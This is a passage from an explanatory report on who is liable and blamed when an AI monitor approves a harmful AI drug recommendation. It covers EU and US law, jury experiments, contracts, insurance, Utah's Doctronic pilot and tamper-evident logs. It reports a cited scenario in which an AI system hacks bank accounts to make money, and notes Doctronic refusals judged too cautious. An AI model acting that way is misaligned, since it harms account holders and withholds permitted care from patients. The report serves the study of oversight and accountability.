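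The directive takes effect through national laws, which are due by December 9, 2026. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that Germany's new law covers apps, software and AI systems from that date. If a country misses the deadline, a family there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

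### Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland

Europe's best-known case on the liability of a checker concerns breast implants. Elisabeth Schmitt received hers in Germany in 2008. Two years later, French authorities found that the manufacturer had used industrial silicone, and she had the implants removed. The manufacturer became insolvent, so she claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had audited its quality system. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

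In *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices. Palmer and Campbell (2017) stress in *Defective medical devices* that the Court still left it to national courts to decide whether patients can sue a notified body directly.

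National courts have reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, because TÜV had no warning signs that would have required it to do more. In 2021 a Paris appeals court found TÜV negligent in a case that many other women brought.

Like a notified body, a monitor exists largely to protect patients who did not choose it and cannot check its work. The differences mostly favour the family. TÜV could say that nobody had asked it to inspect each implant, but a monitor is meant to inspect each recommendation. TÜV supplied a service, so patients had to prove fault, whereas the monitor is a product under the new directive, so the family would not have to. However, TÜV had duties under EU device law, and the maker of an ethics-only monitor may have none.

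*Schmitt* could also apply directly to the running case. If a notified body had certified the monitor as a medical device and ignored signs that the monitor missed drug interactions, the family could try to sue the body under national law.

### The running case with one vendor

If one company sold the hospital both systems as a single product, the family does not have to work out which part failed, because the product as a whole recommended a dangerous drug and labelled it "approved". The company has the test results for both parts and could have measured how often they fail together. It cannot blame another software maker, though it can still blame the hospital and the physician.

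In states that require proof of negligence, the company could argue, like the hospital, that the monitor reduces harm overall. A jury could still ask why a company able to build two AI systems did not add a lookup table. Under strict liability, the overall reduction in harm matters less because the family is suing over a harmful recommendation that the monitor approved.

In the EU, the company is liable for the whole product, including a monitor it bought from a supplier and built in. If the monitor was defective, the family can also claim from the supplier. The supplier has a defence if the defect came from the main product's design or the company's instructions, such as an instruction to leave out drug checks.

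### The running case with two vendors

If the hospital bought the systems separately, as in the original case, the recommender's maker is the easier target because its product proposed the drug. It could argue weakly that the monitor was supposed to catch such errors, but the monitor only failed to stop a danger that the recommender had created. Under the Virginia rule in *Lowe*, the recommender's maker would have to show that it had contributed nothing to the harm.

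The claim against the monitor's maker depends on what it sold and what the physician saw:

| The monitor | Claim in the United States | Claim under the new EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Includes a drug-safety check that missed this interaction | Fairly strong, for defective design or under section 324A | Strong, because the monitor failed at its purpose |
| Checks only ethics, and the screen says so | Very weak | Very weak |
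| Checks only ethics, but the screen says only "approved" | Possible, for failure to warn or a misleading display | Possible, because courts consider how a maker presents its product |
| Includes a drug-safety check that the hospital switched off | Weak, if the maker explained the danger of doing so | Weak, unless the maker should have foreseen this and designed against it |

In the third row, the maker's liability depends heavily on who designed the screen. If the maker supplied the word "approved", the case resembles *Lowe*, where the display falsely reassured the surgeon. If hospital staff shortened a fuller message to that one word, the maker has a good defence.

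The family must also prove that a better monitor would have saved her, which includes showing that the physician would have heeded its warning. The students in Lyell and colleagues' study rarely missed an unsafe drug when the software flagged it, so a court could reasonably conclude that a physician who saw a clear warning about spironolactone would probably have chosen another antibiotic.

If both products are defective under the EU directive, the family can claim the full amount from either maker, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. The recommender's maker is liable for the monitor's defects only if it authorised or consented to the monitor's connection to its product, for example by presenting the monitor as part of that product. Merely allowing other products to connect is not enough. If only the hospital chose to connect the two, each maker is liable for its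 own product. The family would then need test results from both companies, which may never have tested their systems together.

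## Who gets blamed when several people and machines approved

Several companies and people can be legally liable for one patient's death, but liability rules don't determine whom the woman's family, a jury or a licensing board will blame. The hospital in the running case added one machine and one company to the chain behind the prescription when it bought a monitor. Some philosophers argue that long chains like this can leave nobody properly responsible. Other writers expect blame to fall on one person near the end of the chain, even if others contributed.

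### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. He argued that because many officials contribute to a government decision in many ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

The running case has the same structure. The recommender's maker can point out that the hospital had a monitor and a physician to catch errors. The monitor's maker can say that it never offered to check drug interactions. The hospital can say that a physician signed the recommendation, and the physician can say that the hospital supplied it already approved. Each statement may be true, and a family that hears all of them could have nobody to blame.

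Thompson argued that individual officials remain responsible for what they contributed, unless they can plead ignorance or compulsion. He rejected both the view that responsibility belongs automatically to whoever is at the top and the view that it belongs only to the organization as a whole.

*The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* is more pessimistic, arguing that current law often makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable when a hospital, a developer and an outside vendor all play a part. It gives the example of a privacy breach that could be due to either poor supervision by the hospital or a flaw in the developer's product. The argument is weaker for the death in the running case, because China's Civil Code lets the family claim from the hospital without identifying which employee was at fault.

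In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that arises for a different reason. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they control it. But a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither of them could have predicted. Matthias argued that nobody then has enough control to be fairly held responsible, so society must either stop using these machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

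If the monitor is a trained model like MedGuard, no engineer wrote a rule that approved this prescription. Matthias could add that a second learning system makes the result even harder to predict, especially if the makers never tested the two systems together.

### Crumple zones and liability sinks

The researcher Madeleine Elish made nearly the opposite prediction. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control takes the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

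Lawton and colleagues apply a similar idea to medical liability. A clinician can become a "liability sink" for an AI system, drawing liability away from it as a heat sink draws heat away from a device. They compare the clinician to the driver of a partly automated car. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to react, yet the driver would probably be liable under fault-based law such as the United Kingdom's.

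Lawton and colleagues describe the doctor at the end of the chain as a "softer target" because a claim against the doctor needs less evidence, particularly on causation, than a claim against anyone further up. Even without a lawsuit, clinicians involved in a patient's injury can develop depression or post-traumatic stress, and some have killed themselves. Learning from a mistake helps many clinicians recover, but learning is hard when nobody can explain the AI system's error. Lawton and colleagues expect the lesson in such cases to be simply not to trust the machine.

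Elish and Lawton and colleagues predict that blame will concentrate on the nearest human, whereas the problem of many hands and the responsibility gap imply that it will thin out. Both could happen after the same death. The managers and engineers might each get little blame because so many of them contributed, while the physician gets most of it because their signature is easy to find.

Physical closeness to the patient cannot fully explain who gets blamed. The pharmacist handled the tablets after the physician signed, but the physician seems more in control. Lawton and colleagues likewise describe the clinician as the most obvious "driver".

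### Replies to the gap

One reply is that a person's responsibility does not shrink because others are responsible too. If two nurses must each check a dose and both sign without looking, each is as careless as if the other had checked. Compensation is different because the family's loss is a certain amount, which the defendants can split. When five parties each pay a fifth, it is easy to conclude wrongly that each is only a fifth to blame.

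In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard rejects Matthias's conclusion. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can accommodate new technology. Holding someone responsible can mean demanding their reasons, judging what their action reveals about them, or penalizing them, and one of these may be appropriate when another is not. For example, the woman's family could demand that the monitor's maker explain its choice of criteria, even if nobody at the company deserved punishment.

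*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) points out that uncertainty is not new in medicine. Physicians often cannot know whether a patient will respond to a drug, yet people still assign responsibility for the treatment. The paper holds the designer responsible for how the AI system performs, the physician and the institution jointly responsible for using it, and the treating physician responsible for acting on its output. This closes the responsibility gap, but partly by putting the physician in the position that Lawton and colleagues consider unfair.

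Critics of the responsibility gap can also hold people responsible for deciding to rely on a machine. The hospital's managers could foresee that the monitor would approve some harmful prescriptions, even though nobody could have foreseen that it would approve this one. They accepted that risk on their patients' behalf and can be asked to justify doing so. This seems a good answer to Matthias, whose argument depends on each output being unpredictable. If the managers never asked for the monitor's miss rate, they must also answer for not knowing it.

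The reply is stronger against the managers than against the physician, who did not select the monitor or set the number of recommendations to sign in a morning. The physician chose to sign without opening the drug list, but did so under pressure that the managers had created.

### Changing the facts of the running case

There is no gap in responsibility in the original case. The interaction was listed in the reference books, and several people could have acted on it. The monitor's approval removed none of their duties, though a false assurance about what the monitor checked would shift some blame from the physician to whoever gave that assurance.

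If nobody in medicine had yet discovered the drug interaction, perhaps no one would be to blame. The same would be true of a handwritten prescription, so the machines would not have created this gap in responsibility.

The problem of many hands is more serious if everyone made a small, excusable mistake. Suppose the monitor's maker tested thousands of drug pairs but few cases like this one, and the hospital reviewed 100 approvals and found nothing wrong. The physician opened the record but overlooked one line in a long list, and the pharmacist relied on a patient file that was a week out of date. No one's fault seems proportionate to a patient's death from a well-known danger. This problem remains even if responsibility is not a fixed sum to be divided among them, because each fault was small to begin with.

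The hospital is still the best place to look for an answer, since only its managers could have seen how these weaknesses combined. They might owe the family an explanation and a change in procedure even if they deserve little blame. Adding monitors could make cases like this more common, because the people around each one have another reasonable excuse.

The physician is a crumple zone if the job allowed too little real control. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that only appear to give people control. It recommends testing whether reviewers can exercise independent judgment, which requires time, expertise and protection by their organization. A physician who would be reprimanded for falling behind lacks that protection.

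Lawton and colleagues suggest that the AI system could predict the outcome of each treatment option instead of recommending one, and the physician and patient could then discuss the options. For example, a screen could show the expected effect of three antibiotics on the woman's potassium, and the physician could compare them. Lawton and colleagues think clinicians should be more comfortable accepting liability for decisions they understand and control.

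### Mock jurors and the missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects blame in an experiment that Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who missed a lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the case, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

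| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; jurors learned that 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; jurors learned that half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Bettelheim reported in November 2026 that physicians who disagree with AI face greater legal danger. That report draws on this experiment and gives the same figures as the table, 72.9% and 78.7%, so it is not separate evidence.

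The second row is closest to the running case, because the AI system and the human made the same mistake. Jurors were slightly less likely to side with the patient than when there was no AI, but the difference was not statistically significant in either scenario. With about 130 people in each brain-bleed group, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 12 percentage points, so an AI system that agrees with the physician might help the physician considerably or not at all.

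The 1% figure in the third row is the share of the system's reassuring results that are wrong. For a monitor, that is the share of its approvals that are harmful. As the earlier illustration showed, this share can be about 1% even when the monitor misses a fifth of the harmful recommendations, but a physician's lawyer could still use it to impress a jury.

The same research group later tested whether a second look by the radiologist changes the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read about the missed brain bleed. The AI system had flagged the bleed in both versions. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after the alert.

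Mock jurors therefore seem to care about how a physician worked as well as the result. A physician who recorded a decision before seeing the monitor's verdict might benefit in the same way. But the experiment covered only alarms, and an extra reading may impress jurors more when the physician rejects an alarm than when the physician accepts an approval.

### Accepting and rejecting AI advice

In 2020, Tobia and colleagues asked US adults to judge a physician's decision to accept or reject advice from an AI system. In the invented case, the system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a much higher one for a patient with ovarian cancer, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Each person read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The researchers recruited about 2,000 people and analysed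 1,356 after excluding those who failed comprehension checks.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 adults and 248 physicians in Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Higher ratings in the table mean that people found the decision more reasonable.

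| AI advice and the physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

People in all four groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. Among US adults, the gap was 1.9 points in the original experiment and 0.7 in the repeat, so the effect seems real but may be much smaller than it first appeared. When the AI system advised an unusual dose, the later study found no meaningful difference in how reasonable people thought it was to accept or reject the advice.

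These ratings look encouraging for the physician in the running case, who accepted advice to prescribe a common antibiotic. But Tobia and colleagues did not test a version without AI, so they could not tell whether accepting advice reduces blame or rejecting it increases blame. Bernstein and colleagues did test one, and their results suggest that most of the effect comes from rejecting advice. Jurors judged radiologists more harshly for contradicting a correct AI system, but were not clearly more lenient when the AI system had made the same mistake as the radiologist.

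The scenarios also told participants which dose was standard, but in a trial over the woman's death, the two sides would dispute whether her treatment was standard. The experiments all used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate.

### Blame for the hospital

Cambridge Judge Business School describes two experiments on public reactions to hospitals, published in 2026 by Choi, Kim and colleagues. In one, people read about an injury caused by an AI system, a human doctor or both. They held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to pursue legal action, when AI was involved than when only a doctor was.

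The other experiment compared three ways for the doctor and the AI system to work together. The system either did the main task with limited oversight, produced an output for the doctor to review, or contributed to an assessment that the doctor made independently. People blamed the hospital significantly less and were less likely to complain in the third arrangement. The business school's account gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so we can't use it to estimate how much blame a hospital should expect.

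The running case resembles the middle arrangement, in which the doctor reviews the AI system's output. The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaboration. A hospital could abuse that advice by calling its doctors collaborators while giving them only a few seconds for each decision.

Hospital leaders sometimes try to shift blame to a machine. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* describes how Stanford Medical Center distributed its early Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians received doses, though some administrators and remote workers were on the list to get them. The hospital's leaders blamed "very complex algorithms". Some protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks" while holding signs that read "We don't trust them".

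Most people name the clinician when asked directly. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, a survey of 500 people, more than 80% said that a mental health professional who used AI would be responsible for a medical error. When the same people were asked who should ensure that the program is safe, about 46% named the company that created it, 27% the professional and 15% the health system. They seem to have distinguished the treatment decision from the safety of the tool, much as *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* does.

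*From Assistance to Autonomy* summarizes surveys in which the public mostly blamed physicians, while physicians more often blamed developers and institutions. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said of responsibility, "There has to be a physician behind it." The physicians in that study agreed that they were ultimately responsible but objected that they had no control over the systems' design.

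### Blame that lands on a machine

A monitor cannot pay compensation or lose a licence, so when people blame software, it matters where that blame ends up. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) presented 199 US adults with invented accidents involving generative AI, including a voice-cloning scam, a weight-loss plan and a loss of data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

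At first, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in part. When these participants had to withdraw that blame, they often moved part of it to the victim or the user instead of the company. This happened in between 27% and 73% of the relevant answers, depending on how the researchers counted.

In the running case, the physician is the user and the hospital roughly corresponds to the company that deployed the system. If jurors behaved the same way, some of their blame for the recommender and the monitor would shift to the physician. Less should shift to the patient, because she only described her symptoms and took her tablets, whereas the researchers designed their accidents so that the victims contributed, for example by failing to check whether a phone call was genuine.

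This experiment required the shares to add up to 100%, which made fault a fixed sum. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, instead let people rate each party separately from 0 to 100. Fifty participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the system's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. These ratings add up to 123, so people may blame two parties heavily for one harm when they are free to do so.

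People based blame more on who chose the harmful action than on who carried it out. When the user had ordered the hacking, blame for the user rose to 87 and blame for the system fell to 47, even though the system still did the hacking. This suggests that people would blame the physician less if they thought the monitor had made the decision than if they saw it as a tool under the physician's control.

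Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, found the same tendency when a human reviews an AI system's work. They asked 300 young adults about an unjust legal decision. In one version, the reviewer weighed the evidence and the AI system only organized documents. In another, the system did most of the analysis and the reviewer looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming. The responsibility participants assigned to the reviewer fell from 5.6 in the first version to 3.9 in the second on a seven-point scale, while the responsibility they assigned to the system rose from 2.0 to 4.8.

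That result counts against the crumple zone, because people did make allowances for a reviewer with little control, but the evidence is weak. The researchers changed the system's role, the reviewer's authority and the chance to intervene at the same time, and their records do not show exactly how they assigned people to groups or why they left some out. They also asked only about the reviewer and the AI system, so participants could not blame a hospital or company.

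### Whether a second approval spreads the blame

None of these experiments varied the number of automated checks. Carro and Lagnado came closest with two changes to their hacking story. When they added the system's developer, people saw the user as less of a cause of the harm, but their view of the AI system's role did not lessen. When they split the system into a language model and an agent that acted on its output, people saw the agent as the greater cause. By analogy, people might shift some blame from the physician to the monitor's maker, and might hold the recommender more responsible than the monitor because it proposed the drug. But neither part of the split system checked the other, and nobody in the story was a clinician.

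There is some evidence that an extra party can shift blame away from a human user, but no evidence that an extra monitor does. There is also no evidence that blame disappears as the chain gets longer, though people may place some of it on software that cannot be held accountable. Researchers could test the effect of a monitor directly by adding a second AI system's approval to a case like the missed brain bleed. If the effect were as small as the six-point difference Bernstein and colleagues found when the AI system made the same mistake as the radiologist, the study would need nearly 1,000 people in each group to detect it reliably.

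## Assigning responsibility in advance through contracts, insurance and governance

Hospitals and vendors can settle many of these questions before anyone is harmed. Their contracts and insurance policies largely determine who pays, and the hospital's rules determine who watches the monitor and who may switch it off. The hospital in the running case probably accepted some of the risk when it signed the monitor's licence, perhaps without anyone there realizing it.

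### Contracts between hospitals and vendors

Under an indemnity clause, one party agrees to cover the other's losses from certain claims, usually including legal costs. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the past year's fees. A disclaimer denies responsibility for particular results, for example by stating that all medical decisions belong to the clinician. Such a disclaimer helped HeartWise defeat the negligence claim in the Alabama heart-screening case.

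An opinion article on the physicians' website KevinMD (2026) criticises vendor terms that put all the risk from a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. It suggests that investors ask founders how they divide liability between the platform and the prescribing clinician.

An invented example shows how much these clauses matter. Suppose the woman's family wins $2 million, and the court finds the monitor's maker 60% at fault and the hospital, including its physician, 40%. The example leaves out the recommender's maker. The hospital pays $100,000 a year for the monitor, and the monitor's maker spends $300,000 on lawyers. State law lets the family collect the whole award from the hospital, which can then recover the monitor maker's share unless the contract prevents it.

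| What the contract provides | Hospital pays | Monitor's maker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about liability | $0.8 million | $1.5 million |
| A $1 million cap on what the maker owes the hospital | $1.0 million | $1.3 million |
| A cap of one year's fees | $1.9 million | $0.4 million |
| The hospital indemnifies the maker against claims over patient care | $2.3 million | Nothing |

The cap of one year's fees costs the hospital $1.1 million more than a contract that doesn't mention liability. Under the indemnity, the hospital pays for the maker's error and the maker's lawyers.

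Neither clause binds the family, who never signed the contract. If they collected $1.2 million directly from the maker, the cap would not reduce that sum, but the indemnity would let the maker recover the money from the hospital. Many courts require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence, so the hospital could contest the indemnity if its wording is vague.

A hospital with enough bargaining power can ask for a higher cap on claims over patient injuries. It can also ask for the monitor's miss rate on drug interactions, notice before the vendor replaces the underlying model, and access to old versions for testing after an incident. The two vendors in the running case have no contract with each other, so the hospital would have to include a duty to share test results in its contract with each vendor.

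### What insurance covers

A malpractice policy usually covers claims of negligent care against an insured clinician or hospital, even when software was involved. The hospital's policy would therefore probably cover the claim if the physician had signed without reading the drug list. But malpractice insurers commonly exclude liability that a policyholder has only because it agreed to it in a contract. Under the indemnity in the table, this exclusion could leave up to $1.5 million of the hospital's $2.3 million uninsured.

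The monitor's maker may also have a gap in its insurance. Policies for technology companies' errors often exclude bodily injury, while general liability policies cover bodily injury but often exclude professional services. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A small company could therefore hold both kinds of policy and still have no cover when a patient dies, in which case the family could collect only what the company owns.

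Insurance cover is also uncertain when no clinician signs off on a decision. A policy that insures named clinicians for their professional services may not cover a prescription that an AI agent issued alone.

Insurers have few past claims to help them set a price. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) describes AI as entering exam rooms faster than malpractice law can keep up. An insurer could partly make up for the lack of claims by asking for a monitor's miss rate before offering cover. A maker that could not sell its monitor without insurance would then have a strong reason to measure that rate.

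### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

Utah requires companies in its clinical AI pilots to carry insurance for the risks or to insure themselves. The best-known pilot uses Doctronic's AI system to renew prescriptions under a 12-month agreement signed in October 2025. The agreement, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), allows the system to authorize a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal of a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The system may not start a new drug or change the treatment, so it could not have prescribed the antibiotic in the running case. The approved list has about 190 drugs for common conditions and excludes controlled drugs and injections.

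At first, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this stage originally lasted until pharmacists had filled 250 prescriptions in total. The state later changed the threshold to 250 in each group of medications, and it must also approve the move to lighter review. The system can then send renewals in that group straight to the pharmacy, while physicians check a 10% sample (Fortune, 2026). The new threshold is much safer but still modest. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence).

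Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

The 97% figure is generous because a recommendation passed if either of two physicians approved it. If the pattern continued after the change to sampling, out of every 1,000 renewals the system sent to pharmacies, the first physician would have wanted more information on about 90, and neither physician would have approved about 30. A 10% sample would include about 3 of those 30, and the review would come after the system had sent them. Most of the 30 might be harmless, since a physician can want more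 information without having found a danger. Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data, and the state has started an independent review.

The physicians also thought 31% of the system's refusals were too cautious. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who need their drugs but could raise the miss rate, so the earlier results would no longer describe the system in use.

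Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun, and in April 2026 it called for its immediate suspension. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. They have since set up a working group with the board. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, about three months into the pilot, the state knew of no serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits. The safety record is encouraging, but it comes from a period when physicians authorized every refill.

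### Who pays if a renewal harms someone

Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI system, according to IT Brief UK. "We will take the risk," Oskowitz said. Fortune reports that the company believes the policy ensures the system is held to the same legal standards as a doctor. But courts decide what standard applies, and an insurer can only promise to pay for liability. An AI system can't be sued, so the policy helps a patient only if it covers the company or the physicians who work for it. Neither account gives the policy's limit or exclusions, which would determine how much an injured patient could collect.

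The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and the state forbids companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm in their user terms. Self-insurance offers patients less protection, because a new company may have little money to pay a claim. Doctronic must also indemnify the state offices that signed the agreement, but the indemnity doesn't cover physicians or pharmacists.

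Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, even when the physician only approved the protocol and never saw the request. The state presents this as a way to keep a practitioner accountable for each order. The arrangement also resembles the liability sink that Lawton and colleagues describe, because the named physician has little control over any single renewal.

The agreement protects that physician from some professional discipline. Utah's licensing division will not enforce certain rules on unlicensed practice and unprofessional conduct against a clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber. This fits poorly with the state's assurance to the public that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". An injured patient can still sue the physician for compensation.

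JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that Doctronic's insurance could influence how regulators and courts think about responsibility. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI sees the policy as a possible sign that technology companies will accept shared liability, and that he said Utah was considering it. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Utah's pilots included three more companies, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Doctronic's insurance will remain untested until someone makes a claim.

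### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to change what vendors can put in their contracts. Its late October 2026 issue brief targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). The brief also assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the organizations that deploy clinical AI, Vaidya reports.

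In the running case, a ban on making hospitals indemnify vendors would help the hospital only a little unless it also covered caps on vendors' liability. In the invented figures, the hospital would pay $2.3 million with the indemnity, and $1.9 million without it if the vendor's liability were capped at one year's fees.

Besides the liability shield for physicians, the policy the AMA added in November calls for new laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data, Bettelheim reports. The insurance requirement would help families whose claim is against a small company with few assets. The disclosure requirement could give physicians the error rates they currently cannot see, if "performance data" included the miss rate and not just overall accuracy.

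The shield continues a position the AMA took in its earlier comments on the White House's AI action plan, where it asked for liability for AI to be "appropriately apportioned" and for physicians' liability for AI errors to be limited.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI systems' performance, because hospitals have trouble finding flaws in an opaque system. In a reply to the FDA, AdvaMed, which represents device makers, asked the agency to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of risk. This would limit the monitoring that hospitals want developers to do.

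Each group would move costs away from its own members. The hospitals have a good argument about flaws inside a model, which the vendor has to test. But a vendor cannot see that a particular hospital's data feed has dropped the medication list, so the hospital has to check the feed.

### Enterprise liability and no-fault compensation

In a 2021 article, the legal scholar Benny Chan proposed treating physicians, hospitals and the makers of clinical AI systems as a common enterprise. They would be strictly liable together, so a patient would not have to prove which of them had been careless. The monitor's maker would presumably be included. In the running case, the family would have to show that the treatment killed the woman, but not whether the recommender, the monitor or the data feed was at fault.

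Chan argues that this would make it easier for patients to recover compensation and give every member a strong incentive to take care. The hospital, for instance, would want to know the monitor's miss rate because it would share the cost of each miss. But careful members can pay for careless ones. The maker of a monitor honestly described as checking only ethics might have to help compensate a patient harmed by a drug interaction it never offered to check for. And unless the law controlled how members divided the cost among themselves, a hospital that had accepted a low cap in its contract could still end up paying nearly everything.

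A no-fault scheme pays for defined injuries from a fund, whether or not anyone was at fault. New Zealand has used one since 1974 to compensate people for accidental injuries, including many from medical treatment. In return, those covered generally cannot sue for compensation. The United States has a narrower scheme for vaccine injuries, which it funds with a small tax on each dose.

A fund for AI-checked medical advice could charge a levy on each approval:

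levy per approval = injuries per approval × average payment + running costs per approval

If one approval in 100,000 led to a compensable injury and the average payment were $300,000 (both figures are invented), the levy would be $3 per approval plus running costs. A hospital group with 10,000 approvals a day would pay about $11 million a year before running costs.

The main arguments for no-fault compensation are that it is faster and cheaper. In 2006 Studdert, Mello and colleagues reviewed 1,452 closed US malpractice claims and found that cases took an average of five years from injury to resolution. For every dollar paid in compensation, another 54 cents went to lawyers, experts and other administrative costs.

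A no-fault fund's effect on safety is less clear. If the charge were the same $3 for every monitor, a maker would save nothing by halving its monitor's miss rate. The fund could charge more for worse monitors, but someone would have to measure how well each one performs. The family might also lose the chance to make the monitor's maker explain itself in court, so the scheme would need another forum for that. Chan's plan keeps more pressure on the companies and hospitals, while a no-fault fund would probably pay the family sooner.

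### What a hospital has to settle

None of these compensation plans determines who looks after the monitor from day to day. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on using AI in health care. Its seven elements cover governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, incident reporting, risk and bias, and training. They apply to AI tools in general, so a hospital still has to work out what they require when one system checks another. For a monitor, it needs to settle at least the following:

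| What the hospital settles | What this could have changed in the running case |
|---|---|
| A named owner for the monitor | Somebody would have had to know that it did not check drug interactions |
| A record of what it received and which rules applied | The family could have learned whether it received the medication list |
| Authority to stop it | A pharmacist who noticed a pattern would have known whom to call |
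| Incident reporting | Earlier cases of high potassium would have reached the owner and the maker |
| Audits of both approvals and blocks | The hospital would have had an estimate of the miss rate |

The monitor's owner needs clinical authority as well as technical access. An IT manager can confirm that the monitor is running, but may be unable to require physicians to keep their ordinary interaction alerts. It also helps if the owner's performance targets do not depend on how quickly recommendations pass the monitor's review.

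### Keeping records that people can trust

After a death, the people who control a monitor's log may have reasons to change it. ClinGuard, the rule-based gate for care coordination, keeps a ledger designed to expose such changes. For each proposed action, the ledger uses hashes to bind the data, the proposal, the verdict and the action. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, so editing an old entry invalidates every entry after it.

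Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes tampering detectable but doesn't prevent it. Someone with enough access could cut off the end of the ledger, or replace both the ledger and the software that checks it. ClinGuard's design therefore requires the hospital to send the latest hash to an outside witness at regular intervals, store the ledger where nobody can overwrite it, and give oversight staff a read-only copy. In a bench test, adding an entry took less than 0.04 milliseconds and checking 100,000 entries took about two-thirds of a second, so computing time is not a good reason to go without a ledger.

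ClinGuard also records which version of the software produced each verdict. That would help the family's experts rerun the woman's case, but only if the hospital has kept the software and data, because a hash cannot recreate them. The ledger could show that the medication list was missing, but not that a list was accurate. It might settle what the monitor received, though lawyers could still argue about what a careful hospital would have done.

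### The alarm for near-total agreement

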